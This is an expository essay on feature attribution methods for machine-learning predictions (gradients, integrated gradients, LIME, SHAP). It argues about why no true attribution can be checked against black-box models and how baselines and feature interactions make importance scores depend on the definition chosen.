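# Why the true feature importances behind a single prediction are unavailable, and how explanations can be checked

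## What is a feature attribution, and what would its true answer be?

A feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each feature a score for how much it contributed to that prediction. Features are the model's inputs, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and glucose level, and the prediction might be the probability that the patient has diabetes. A method that produces attributions is called an explainer. Researchers have published dozens of explainers since the early 2010s, largely because machine-learning models now inform decisions about medical care, loans and parole. Many of these models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot say why the model made a given prediction.

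An attribution is much harder to check than a prediction. We can in principle check a diabetes prediction simply by finding out whether the patient has diabetes, but nobody has a record of how much the glucose reading really contributed to the model's output.

### One prediction, one list of scores

Suppose a model $f$ takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ with $d$ features and outputs a single number $f(x)$. If the model sorts inputs into classes, $f(x)$ is its score or probability for one class. An explainer takes $f$ and $x$ and returns a vector $\phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d)$, where $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$. A positive score usually means that the feature raised the output, and a negative score that it lowered it.

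Many explainers also produce scores that add up to the difference between the model's prediction and a reference prediction. Suppose a model gives one patient a diabetes probability of 0.8 and a reference patient 0.3. The attribution then splits this difference of 0.5 among the features, for example 0.4 to glucose, 0.2 to age and −0.1 to blood pressure.

An attribution of this kind is local, meaning that it concerns one input, and the next patient can get a quite different list. A global explanation describes the whole model with one list for all inputs. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It* (Akhavan Rahnama, 2023) gives as examples the weights of a linear model and the importance scores that come with tree-based models. Local and global importance can differ. For example, insulin might matter little across a hospital's patients but still decide the prediction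 for one of them.

### The baseline

Saying that a feature contributed to a model's output means comparing that output with the one the model would give without the feature. Most models, however, cannot accept a missing feature. A network with an input for glucose, for example, must receive a number there. The explainer therefore has to substitute some value, called the baseline.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, liken this to how people assign blame by imagining what would have happened without the supposed cause. They recommend a baseline at which the prediction is neutral, such as an all-black image for a network that recognises objects. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices: all zeros, the average of the data, a random draw from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. Each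 choice implies a different idea of what it means for a feature to be missing, a connection that *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explores for image classifiers. Some of the usual choices make little sense in medicine, since no living patient has a glucose reading of zero. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, discuss how to choose medically meaningful baselines.

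### How four explainers arrive at their scores

The plain gradient is the simplest of the common methods. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and the size of a weight shows how much its input matters. Very close to any given input, a linear function approximates a nonlinear deep network, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the output with respect to each feature. One backward pass computes all of them. A feature's score is the rate at which the output changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed, so the method needs no baseline.

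A gradient registers only slight changes, so it can miss a feature that mattered a great deal. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with one input that computes $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$. The output climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there. At $x = 2$ the curve is flat, the gradient is zero, and the only feature in the model gets no credit for the output. Their own method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

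$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path to $x = 2$ and 0 along the second half. Multiplying the average gradient of 1/2 by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. Integrated gradients scores always sum to $f(x) - f(x')$. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

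LIME needs no derivatives and works on any model that returns an output for an input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to make many altered copies of the input, run the model on each copy, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to the results. The copies closest to the original count most. In symbols, LIME looks for the $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z) \, \bigl( f(z) - g(z) \bigr)^2$$

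where $z$ runs over the altered copies and the weight $\pi_x(z)$ shrinks as $z$ gets further from $x$. A penalty on complexity, or a cap on the number of features, keeps $g$ short enough to read. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution. For a text the copies lack some of the words, and for a picture they have patches in grey.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes the extra steps LIME needs for tables of numbers. The standard software divides the range of each feature into bins, four by default. For each altered copy, it picks a random bin for each feature, draws a value from that bin, and records whether the original value falls in the same bin. The linear model is fitted only to these yes-or-no records. A LIME score in a medical table therefore belongs to a statement such as "glucose lies between these two values", and a patient just across the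 edge of a bin can get a completely different explanation. The user also chooses the width of the neighbourhood, and Garreau and von Luxburg proved that some widths can make a coefficient cancel out to zero.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players, and called the result SHAP. Here the features are the players and the prediction is the winnings. Let $N$ be the set of all $d$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the output to expect from the model when one knows only the features in a subset $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

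$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \bigl[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr]$$

The bracketed term is the change in the expected output when we add feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ when we add features one at a time in random order. So $\phi_i$ is the average change from adding feature $i$, over every possible order. When no features are known, the expected output is the average prediction over the data. This average is the baseline, and the scores sum to $f(x)$ minus this baseline.

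Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given $v$, these are the only scores of their additive type that satisfy three conditions they consider desirable, one of which is that the scores add up correctly. The proof does not determine which $v$ to use. Computing the sum exactly requires evaluating $v$ for every subset of features, which is generally infeasible beyond about 20 features. Kernel SHAP, the version for arbitrary models, estimates the scores with a weighted linear regression on a sample of subsets. It resembles LIME but uses different weights and usually replaces absent features with values from reference data.

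Sarpong and Commey show how much attributions depend on the baseline, using a model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$. At the input $(1, 1)$, the output is 1. With a baseline of $(0, 0)$, neither feature changes the output on its own, and integrated gradients and the Shapley formula both give each feature 1/2. With a baseline of $(1, 0)$, the first feature already has its final value, so integrated gradients gives it 0 and gives the second feature 1. The plain gradient at the same input is 1 for each feature, which adds up to twice the output.

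### Four attributions for one patient

Disagreement of this sort also turns up in ordinary use. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, took a neural network that predicts diabetes on the Pima Indians dataset, a standard collection of medical records, and ran four explainers on a single prediction. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, returned to the same case. The patient was 37 years old and had had four pregnancies, with a glucose reading of 154, a body mass index (BMI) of 31.3, a blood pressure of 72 and an insulin reading of 126. The network predicted diabetes. These are the features that stood out in each attribution:

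| Explainer | Towards diabetes | Against diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Diabetes pedigree function (a score for family history), the most important feature | |
| SHAP | Glucose, the most important feature | BMI |
| LIME | Glucose, BMI | Insulin |
| Integrated gradients | Glucose, BMI | Blood pressure |

The network, the patient and the prediction are the same in every row. But a doctor who saw the SHAP result would take the patient's BMI as evidence against diabetes, while one who saw the LIME result would take it as evidence for diabetes. A doctor who saw only the gradients would focus on family history.

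Some of this disagreement may come from the baselines. Suppose a linear model with independent features always predicts a higher risk for a higher BMI. The SHAP score for BMI is then its weight times the difference between the patient's BMI, 31.3, and the average in the data. If the average is above 31.3, the score is negative. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero multiplies the same weight by 31.3, so its score is positive. Both calculations are correct. The baselines may not explain the disagreement over BMI in the actual network, which is not linear. Rawal and colleagues suspect that many such disagreements arise instead because LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs unlike any real patient.

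This case is not unusual. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical ranking of the features and 0 means no relation. Someone who has to act on an attribution therefore needs a way to tell which one to believe, and the attributions themselves don't provide one.

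### Ground truth

The obvious way to check an attribution would be to compare it with the correct one. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) write this correct attribution as a vector $g = (g_1, \dots, g_d)$, where $g_i$ is the true contribution of feature $i$ to the model's prediction. For the diabetes patient, it would contain one number for glucose, one for BMI and so on, and would show whether BMI's contribution was positive or negative. Akhavan Rahnama argues that nobody can extract such a vector from a black-box model, because a model that yielded it would not be a black box. It is also unclear whether "true contribution" has a single definition.

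"Ground truth" is an awkward term here because in most of machine learning it means the correct label, such as a patient's actual diagnosis. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that even when people apply the term to features, they can mean either the features that determine the label in the world (what makes patients diabetic, for example) or the features that moved this model's output. A medical textbook can help identify the first set but not the second, because the model may have learned something quite different from what is in the textbook.

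Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the wrong feature. They used 20 photographs, picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow, or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like. A correct attribution for this model had to give the snow the high score, even though the real difference between a wolf and a husky lies in the animal.

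They then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. At first, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing LIME's explanations, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

Feature attributions are supposed to answer the second question, about the model, and this experiment shows why. Anyone who judged the attribution by the facts about wolves would have called it a failure, even though it had exposed the classifier's fault. Garreau and von Luxburg describe a similar case from earlier work by Caruana and colleagues, in which a model predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk, probably because hospitals had treated them faster. A correct attribution for an asthmatic patient would show asthma lowering the predicted risk, even though that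 is medically wrong.

### Faithful and plausible attributions

An attribution is faithful if it accurately answers the question about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation looks to people. For the husky in the snow, an attribution that picked out the muzzle and ears would be very plausible but not at all faithful. The paper argues that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model will lose something.

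People easily mistake a plausible explanation for a faithful one, and an explanation can measurably help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's answers by highlighting words in a text. It highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with odd-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show which words the model had used. They warn that in a courtroom, an explanation that convinces a judge but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome.

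Matching the model's outputs does not guarantee faithfulness either. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses models that predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. Most of these models use age and criminal history but not race. Because both features correlate with race, a second model that used race could reproduce the predictions fairly well, but it would "explain" them by a feature that the original never had as an input. Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the outputs of COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history.

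### Secret models and incomprehensible ones

Outsiders have trouble understanding COMPAS partly because its owner keeps the formula private. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is proprietary or if its function is too complicated for any human to comprehend. Someone who can only feed inputs to a model and see its outputs can run LIME or Kernel SHAP on it but normally cannot compute its gradients. If the hidden formula is simple, disclosing it would let people understand the model. The COMPAS formula could conceivably be simple, since Rudin reports that three short rules about age and past crimes predict new arrests as accurately as COMPAS does.

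Disclosure helps much less with a large neural network. Garreau and von Luxburg note that even when someone can read such a model's code and look up every coefficient, it can still be very hard to understand how it made a particular prediction, because it has so many parameters and such a complicated architecture. The diabetes network is an example. Its weights were available, since plain gradients and integrated gradients both require derivatives computed from them, but the four explainers still gave four different answers.

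## Why can the true importances not be read off a black-box model?

Anyone choosing between the four attributions of the diabetes prediction would like to compare each of them with the true one. Akhavan Rahnama finds a contradiction in this wish. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A direct check of an attribution compares it with the true scores for that prediction.
2. Only the model can supply the true scores, because they describe what the model did and not how things are in the world.
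3. A black box is a model from which people cannot extract such scores.
4. If people could extract them, the model would not be a black box, and nobody would need an explainer for it.

So nobody can directly check an attribution for exactly those models that need explainers.

Akhavan Rahnama states the conclusion cautiously, once as a limit on how fine-grained and accurate the true scores can be, and once by calling the check "challenging, if not impossible". The caution is justified because the conclusion depends heavily on the definition of a black box. People usually call a model a black box because they do not understand it, but the argument needs the stronger condition that no procedure can extract the scores. Even if a model is far too complicated to understand, someone could still obtain certain numbers from it by feeding it the right inputs.

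### Earlier versions

The idea is older than Akhavan Rahnama's paper. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) wrote that there is no ground truth, because if we knew what was important to the model, we would not have to estimate it. *c-Eval* (2019), which proposes a way to score explanations of image classifiers, likewise attributes the lack of correct explanations to many neural networks remaining black boxes.

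Jacovi and Goldberg applied the same reasoning to human judges. People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. For similar reasons, researchers cannot test explainers against a set of correct explanations collected from people. This version of the argument is the hardest to dispute because it rules out only human judgement, whereas Hooker and colleagues and Akhavan Rahnama seem to rule out every source of true scores, including computation.

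People cannot identify the true importances by marking the features that any sensible model would use, because the model may not reason as people do. *Towards a Unified Evaluation of Explanation Methods without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) concludes that, strictly speaking, nobody can annotate the true explanation for a neural network for this reason. It gives the example of researchers who added an irrelevant object to each picture and expected a good attribution to give the object's pixels a score of zero. If a badly trained network had learned to use the object, a correct attribution would give those pixels a high score and fail the test.

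In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a model on RACE, a dataset in which each item has a text, a question about it and several possible answers. The model chose the right answer 65.7% of the time. When they replaced every question with an empty string, the model still gave its original answer on 64.0% of the items, and on most of these its confidence fell by less than 0.1. A person asked to highlight the words that matter would surely highlight some in the question, but for many of these predictions that would probably misdescribe what the model relied on.

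Ju and colleagues call the reasoning of deep models "inaccessible" and say that this is why researchers invent substitute checks. But their own experiment gave them some access. By running the model on altered inputs, they learned that it often did not need the question. (The question may still have had an influence when it was present, since the model may have had two ways of reaching the same answer.) So the experiment supports the claim that people cannot supply the true scores from their own knowledge, but not the claim that nobody can learn anything about how the model works.

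As recently as September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blamed much of the unreliability of current evaluation measures on the lack of an external reference. They compare this to clustering, where an algorithm sorts data into groups but there are no correct groups to check the result against. They also cite a review by Dembinsky and colleagues that found more than 400 measures for evaluating explanations.

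### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

Rudin makes a related but broader claim, that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong". An explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and we would no longer need the original. Lundberg and Lee had similarly written that a simple model is its own best explanation, but that a complex model needs a simpler approximation because people cannot follow it. Rudin draws the harsher conclusion that if explanations agree with the model in 90% of cases, a user who cannot tell which 10% are wrong cannot trust any of them.

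Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of what the first one does. An attribution is much smaller, just a list of scores for one prediction, and it is less clear that such a list must be wrong. For the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, with a baseline of $(0, 0)$, the Shapley scores are 1/2 each. They are also 1/2 each for a different model, $(x_1 + x_2)/2$, even though at $(1, 0)$ the first model gives 0 and the second gives 1/2. The list $(1/2, 1/2)$ could not replace either model, but it is the exact answer for both if we asked for the Shapley value with this baseline.

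Jacovi and Goldberg infer that because any explanation loses information, it must depart from the model's reasoning on some inputs. The example does show such a loss, because two different calculations produce the same attribution. But the attribution is false only if someone reads more into it, for instance that the two features act separately in the product model. Rudin's argument therefore works well against the claim that a simple model can stand in for a complicated one everywhere, but it does not show that every attribution for a single prediction is incorrect.

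Several philosophers have instead replied to Rudin that explanations can be useful even though they contain falsehoods. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, points out that students who learn Newtonian mechanics come to understand why objects fall, although the theory is strictly false. Fleisher thinks LIME's linear models can help people understand a network in the same way.

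Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that falsehood itself is not the problem, but asks which falsehoods are harmless. The ideal gas law assumes that the particles of a gas do not interact. At low pressure and high temperature, their interactions barely affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related, so the false assumption helps to show what does matter. Sullivan contrasts this with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, but nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. As a result, it overstated farms' share of the pollution.

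This comparison is uncomfortable because an attribution also distributes responsibility. Physicists know that the gas law is a harmless simplification because they can calculate the corrections for interacting particles and see that they are tiny under the right conditions. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) says that simplified explanations remain valuable if we stay aware of where they depart from the truth, but the user of an attribution usually doesn't know where it does. Fleisher notes that we can count how often LIME's linear model agrees with the black box on the altered copies, though Rudin's example of the two models for predicting arrests shows that similar outputs can come from different features. Sullivan concludes that the leading methods for scoring features fail as idealisations. The philosophers therefore have a good answer to the claim that an explanation must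 be perfectly accurate to be worth having, but they still need a way to measure how inaccurate a given explanation is.

### A slow standard for a fast method

The contradiction argument also leaves out how difficult a more reliable method can be to use. A biopsy is generally a more reliable test for cancer than a scan, but it is slow and invasive, so hospitals use scans too. Researchers compare the two in a sample of patients, find out how often the scan is wrong, and then use the scan on many more people.

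Explainers could work in the same way. Imagine that a team could establish the true scores for a prediction, but needed a week for each one. After 200 weeks it could test LIME, SHAP and other explainers on those 200 predictions and use the best of them on the next million. The model would still be a black box for all the other predictions, and for anyone who couldn't spend a week on each one. So the fourth step of the argument is false as it stands. We can need an explainer even when the true scores can be established, because getting them every time would take too long.

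Zhang and colleagues did something similar for image classifiers, treating the Shapley value as the correct score for each pixel. Computing Shapley values exactly for a whole image is infeasible, so they estimated them from random samples. Getting a precise estimate for every pixel would still be slow, so they compared averages. For each explainer, they took the set of pixels it scored highest (or lowest) and compared the average of those scores with the average of those pixels' estimated Shapley values. Random errors in the individual estimates partly cancel out in an average, so a set of 100 pixels takes about a hundredth of the computation that equally precise estimates for each pixel would need.

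They applied their measures to nine explainers. One of these, Deep SHAP, was designed by Lundberg and Lee to approximate Shapley values in neural networks quickly. Rather surprisingly, its results were further from the estimated Shapley values than those of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer. Comparing fast methods with a standard that takes much more computation can thus reveal things we could not have guessed from the methods' design.

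The best reply is that the Shapley value is not much like a biopsy. Doctors have reasons to trust a biopsy that do not depend on scans, because a pathologist looks at the tissue itself and doctors have long experience of what happens to patients whose cells look a certain way. Nobody has comparable evidence that Shapley values capture what a network did. They come from a formula that some of the explainers under test also use. The comparison with medicine shows that a standard for attributions that takes a lot of work to apply is possible in principle, but we would still have to find one.

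Even with a good standard, the sample could mislead, because the predictions a team managed to work out by hand would probably be the simpler ones. An explainer that did well on those might do badly on the rest. Jacovi and Goldberg would accept such limited results. They suggest grading faithfulness separately for different models and tasks, or for different regions of the input space, so that an explainer can be good enough in one region without being good everywhere.

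### Exact scores from a model nobody understands

A more direct objection is that some scores are defined entirely by a model's outputs on a finite list of inputs, so anyone who can run the model can compute them exactly. The Shapley value with a fixed baseline is one such score. For each subset of features, we set those features to the patient's values and the others to their baseline values, then record the output.

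Suppose a model has only two features, glucose and BMI, and that it gives these outputs for one patient:

| Features set to the patient's values | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 |
| Glucose only | 0.6 |
| BMI only | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.8 |

Glucose adds 0.3 if we put it in first and 0.4 if we put it in after BMI, so its Shapley value is

$$\phi_{\text{glucose}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.6 - 0.3) + (0.8 - 0.4)\bigr] = 0.35$$

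BMI adds 0.1 if it goes in first and 0.2 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.5, the difference between 0.3 and 0.8. We calculated them without knowing anything about the inside of the model, which could be a short formula or a network with a billion parameters.

With $d$ features there are $2^d$ subsets, so the method takes 1,024 evaluations for 10 features, about a million for 20 and over a billion for 30. At a thousand evaluations per second, 30 features would take around twelve days, which is slow for one patient but possible. The diabetes dataset has eight features, so 256 evaluations would be enough. Averaging over 100 reference patients instead of using a single baseline would raise this to at most 25,600.

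The exactness depends on fixing the baseline or the reference patients in advance. Under Lundberg and Lee's definition of $v(S)$, knowing that a patient has high glucose should change which BMI values we consider likely. We cannot learn how glucose and BMI are related in real patients by querying the model, however many times we do it. We would need data and further assumptions. Lundberg and Lee's practical methods usually avoid this problem by assuming that the features are independent.

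Exact scores are very useful for checking estimates of Shapley values. If Kernel SHAP returned 0.31 for glucose in the example, with the same baseline, we would know that its sampling had introduced an error of 0.04. Developers of faster estimation methods should run this check whenever there are few enough features to compute the exact scores.

The check can't establish whether the Shapley value is the right thing to estimate. We could also use the same four outputs to define a feature's importance as the drop in the output when we remove only that feature from the full input. Glucose then gets $0.8 - 0.4 = 0.4$ and BMI gets $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. These scores differ from the Shapley values by 0.05 for each feature, and which set is wrong depends on which we take as the true importances. Both calculations are exact, so more computation won't decide between them.

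Miró-Nicolau and colleagues in fact adopt the drop in the output as their ground truth. For a component $S_j$ of the input, such as a part of a picture, they define

$$g_j = f(x) - f(x \setminus S_j)$$

where $x \setminus S_j$ is the input without that component. They use artificial data so that they can take a component away cleanly, which avoids some of the trouble with unnatural inputs. But they give the same expression earlier in the paper as a common way for explainers to estimate importance. An explainer that calculated it with the same removals would get full marks by construction. Ju and colleagues warn against this general pattern. When researchers grade one attribution method against another, they measure how similar the two are, which need not tell us how faithful either is.

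Lundberg and Lee's uniqueness proof does not settle the matter either, because people need not accept its conditions. One condition, consistency, requires that a feature's score not go down when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. This is reasonable, but people can want other things from an attribution. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and that users should report those assumptions along with the scores.

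If Shapley values with a given baseline are the true importances, then the third step of the contradiction argument is false, because anyone can extract them from the diabetes network with 256 queries and the network will be just as hard to understand afterwards. To save the argument, a defender has to say that these numbers are not the true importances, or at least that no one has shown that they are. I think this reply is right, in the sense that nothing in the calculation refutes it, but it changes the argument. The argument now rests on our having no good reason to call any particular scores the true ones, rather than on the scores being impossible to extract from the model.

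### Seeing every parameter

Having the weights of the diabetes network was not enough to tell which of its attributions was right. Still, it seems strange to call a network's reasoning inaccessible when we can inspect the whole calculation.

Fleisher, following Burrell, says that a model may be opaque because it is secret, because it is complex, or because the people it affects lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Complexity can make a model opaque even to experts. The developers of a neural network know how each unit turns its inputs into a signal, how the units connect, and how training set the strength of the connections, but they often cannot say what a given unit or layer contributes to the result. Fleisher adds that even if they could match every part of a network to something in the world, the features it tracked might be so complicated that they looked arbitrary to us.

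A well-known experiment on a computer chip illustrates how little access can achieve. Jonas and Kording studied a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers, with the methods that neuroscientists use on brains. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* describes how they disabled each transistor in turn and watched the effect on three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on the games. Removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three from loading, and removing some transistors damaged only one game.

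These results are complete and exact, and the researchers could see everything in the simulation. But knowing that Donkey Kong fails without a certain transistor doesn't explain what that transistor does. Benster explains in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that an electrical engineer would want a description of the modules, such as the part that adds numbers, and the smaller parts that make up each module. A list of essential transistors does not provide this description.

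The same is true of the diabetes network. A full record of its arithmetic correctly describes how it arrived at the prediction, but the record doesn't contain an importance for glucose, such as 0.35. To get one, we have to apply a formula to the record. That means choosing between formulas again, and we can't determine which to use from the weights.

The obstacle may not be permanent. Engineers understand the 6502 chip because people designed it module by module. Researchers might in time understand a trained network, or the part of it that produced a certain prediction, in a similar way. The contradiction argument doesn't rule this out. The network would gradually stop being a black box, and people would eventually have grounds for judging its attributions that they lack today.

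*No silver bullet* argues that even models commonly considered interpretable, such as decision trees, need explaining, and notes that nobody has a rigorous definition of an interpretable model. For example, a tree might first test whether a patient is over 50. Whatever the result, it then tests whether glucose is above 140, and predicts diabetes if it is. Someone who follows the path for a 60-year-old patient with high glucose will see two conditions, "over 50" and "glucose above 140", and may take both to be reasons for the prediction. They would have to look at the other branch to see that age made no difference. This would be tedious in a tree with hundreds of branches, so a program that did it would be useful, even though nothing about the tree is hidden or hard to follow.

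### The argument without the contradiction

A more modest argument holds, even though the claim of a contradiction does not. To check an attribution directly, we need scores that we have reason to accept independently of the explainers we are testing. Human judgement cannot provide them, because a model may rely on things no person would think of, as the model that answered without its questions did. Running the model or reading its parameters gives us the exact value of any formula we choose, but no reason to think the formula measures importance. Understanding how the model reached its prediction might give us such a reason, but we lack that understanding when the model is a black box.

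This version allows for exceptions, because it applies to a particular model, or even a particular prediction, only for as long as people do not understand it. Some questions about black boxes can also still be answered. We can find out what the diabetes network would output if the patient's BMI were 25 and everything else stayed the same by running the network once. It is harder to establish how much BMI contributed. With a fixed baseline, the doctor could use 256 evaluations to calculate the exact Shapley value for BMI and check whether the SHAP software had estimated it well, but would still not know whether to believe SHAP or LIME.

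## If a model were fully understood, would its feature importances be settled?

A model that multiplies its two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, is simple enough to understand completely. At the input $(2, 3)$ the output is 6, and we want to know how much each feature contributed.

The gradient is $(x_2, x_1)$, which here is $(3, 2)$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 adds 0.03 to the output, while raising $x_2$ by 0.01 adds only 0.02, so $x_1$ looks more important. The Shapley value with a baseline of $(0, 0)$ makes the two features equal. Either feature on its own leaves the output at 0, so whichever we add second brings the whole 6, and the average over the two orders is $(3, 3)$. With a baseline of $(1, 1)$, the output is 1 when neither feature has its actual value, 2 with only $x_1$, 3 with only $x_2$, and 6 with both. The scores are then

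$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(2 - 1) + (6 - 3)\bigr] = 2, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(3 - 1) + (6 - 2)\bigr] = 3,$$

and $x_2$ is more important.

| Definition of importance | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 |
| Shapley value, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 3 | 3 |
| Shapley value, baseline $(1, 1)$ | 2 | 3 |

Every row is correct, and we can't choose between them by learning more about the model because we already know everything about it. The gradient describes small changes around $(2, 3)$, while the Shapley values divide up the whole change from 0 to 6 or from 1 to 6. Which feature mattered more depends on which of these the person asking means.

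The context often makes clear which baseline to use. If a family bought one theatre ticket for 1 euro last year and two tickets at 3 euros each this year, then $(1, 1)$ is the obvious baseline for explaining why the bill went up by 5 euros. But that baseline comes from what the family wants to know, and nobody could find it by studying multiplication.

### Splitting an interaction

Even when everyone agrees on the baseline, the 5 euros do not divide neatly between the number of tickets and the price. We can rewrite the bill as

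$$x_1 x_2 = 1 + (x_1 - 1) + (x_2 - 1) + (x_1 - 1)(x_2 - 1),$$

which at $(2, 3)$ is $6 = 1 + 1 + 2 + 2$. Buying a second ticket at the old price would have added 1 euro. Paying the new price for a single ticket would have added 2 euros. The remaining 2 euros are there only because the family did both, and this part is called an interaction.

An attribution with one score per feature has to divide those 2 euros between the features. The Shapley value gives half to each, which is how we got $(2, 3)$. If we count the extra ticket first and the price rise second, the whole interaction goes to the price and the scores are $(1, 4)$. If we count the price rise first, they are $(3, 2)$, and the number of tickets becomes the more important feature. An equal split is a sensible convention, but all three pairs of scores are equally consistent with the bill.

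In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) point out that no unique sum of separate feature effects can perfectly describe a model whose features interact, and that the common explainers distribute the interactions differently. They cite Orlenko and Moore, who compared several importance measures, including SHAP, on simulated genetic data. The measures could identify the genes with the largest separate effects, but they gave different results for the genes that acted in combination.

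Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, worked out exactly what the Shapley value does with interactions. Let $f_i$ be the separate effect of feature $i$, $f_{ij}$ the interaction of features $i$ and $j$, and so on. Then

$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac{1}{3} \sum_{j < k} f_{ijk} + \dots$$

so every interaction is split evenly among the features that take part in it. One consequence is that a feature can take part in several interactions and still get a score of zero. Take $f = x_1 x_2 - x_1 x_3$ at $(1, 1, 1)$, with a baseline of zeros. The first feature gets $1/2$ from the first product and $-1/2$ from the second, for a total of 0. Changing $x_1$ alone indeed does nothing at this input, but if $x_3$ were 0, the output would depend on $x_1$ entirely.

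### Reporting the interactions as well

One could report interactions separately instead of including them in the scores of single features. Bordt and von Luxburg designed a family of explanations called n-Shapley values for this purpose. With $n = 1$ they are the ordinary Shapley values, with $n = 2$ they include a score for every pair of features, and with $n = d$ they include every interaction and fully describe how the model's output is built up. For the theatre bill, the full list is 1 euro for the extra ticket, 2 euros for the price rise and 2 euros for the combination.

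The extra scores can distinguish models that have the same ordinary Shapley values. With a baseline of zeros, the product $x_1 x_2$ and the average $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ have identical Shapley values at $(1, 1)$. With the extra scores, the product gets 0 for each feature and 1 for their interaction, while the average gets $1/2$ for each feature and 0 for their interaction.

We still have to choose a baseline, however. For the product at $(2, 3)$, a baseline of $(0, 0)$ gives individual effects of 0 and 0 and an interaction of 6, while a baseline of $(1, 1)$ gives individual effects of 1 and 2 and an interaction of 2. Bordt and von Luxburg proved that each way of defining absent features corresponds to its own way of breaking the function into terms, and vice versa. Reporting interactions therefore avoids having to decide how to split them, but what counts as an interaction still depends on how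 we define absence.

The lists also get long. Eight features, as in the diabetes data, have 255 separate effects and interactions. Bordt and von Luxburg tested how well these can be estimated on an artificial checkerboard pattern whose value depends on several features at once. With up to a million samples, they could measure a three-way interaction precisely, but could only detect that a seven-way interaction was there. And people may prefer the simpler format anyway. In a user study by Tan and colleagues, machine-learning practitioners made better use of additive explanations than of decision trees that showed interactions, although the trees tended to describe the model more accurately. (Those explanations covered whole models, so single predictions might turn out differently.)

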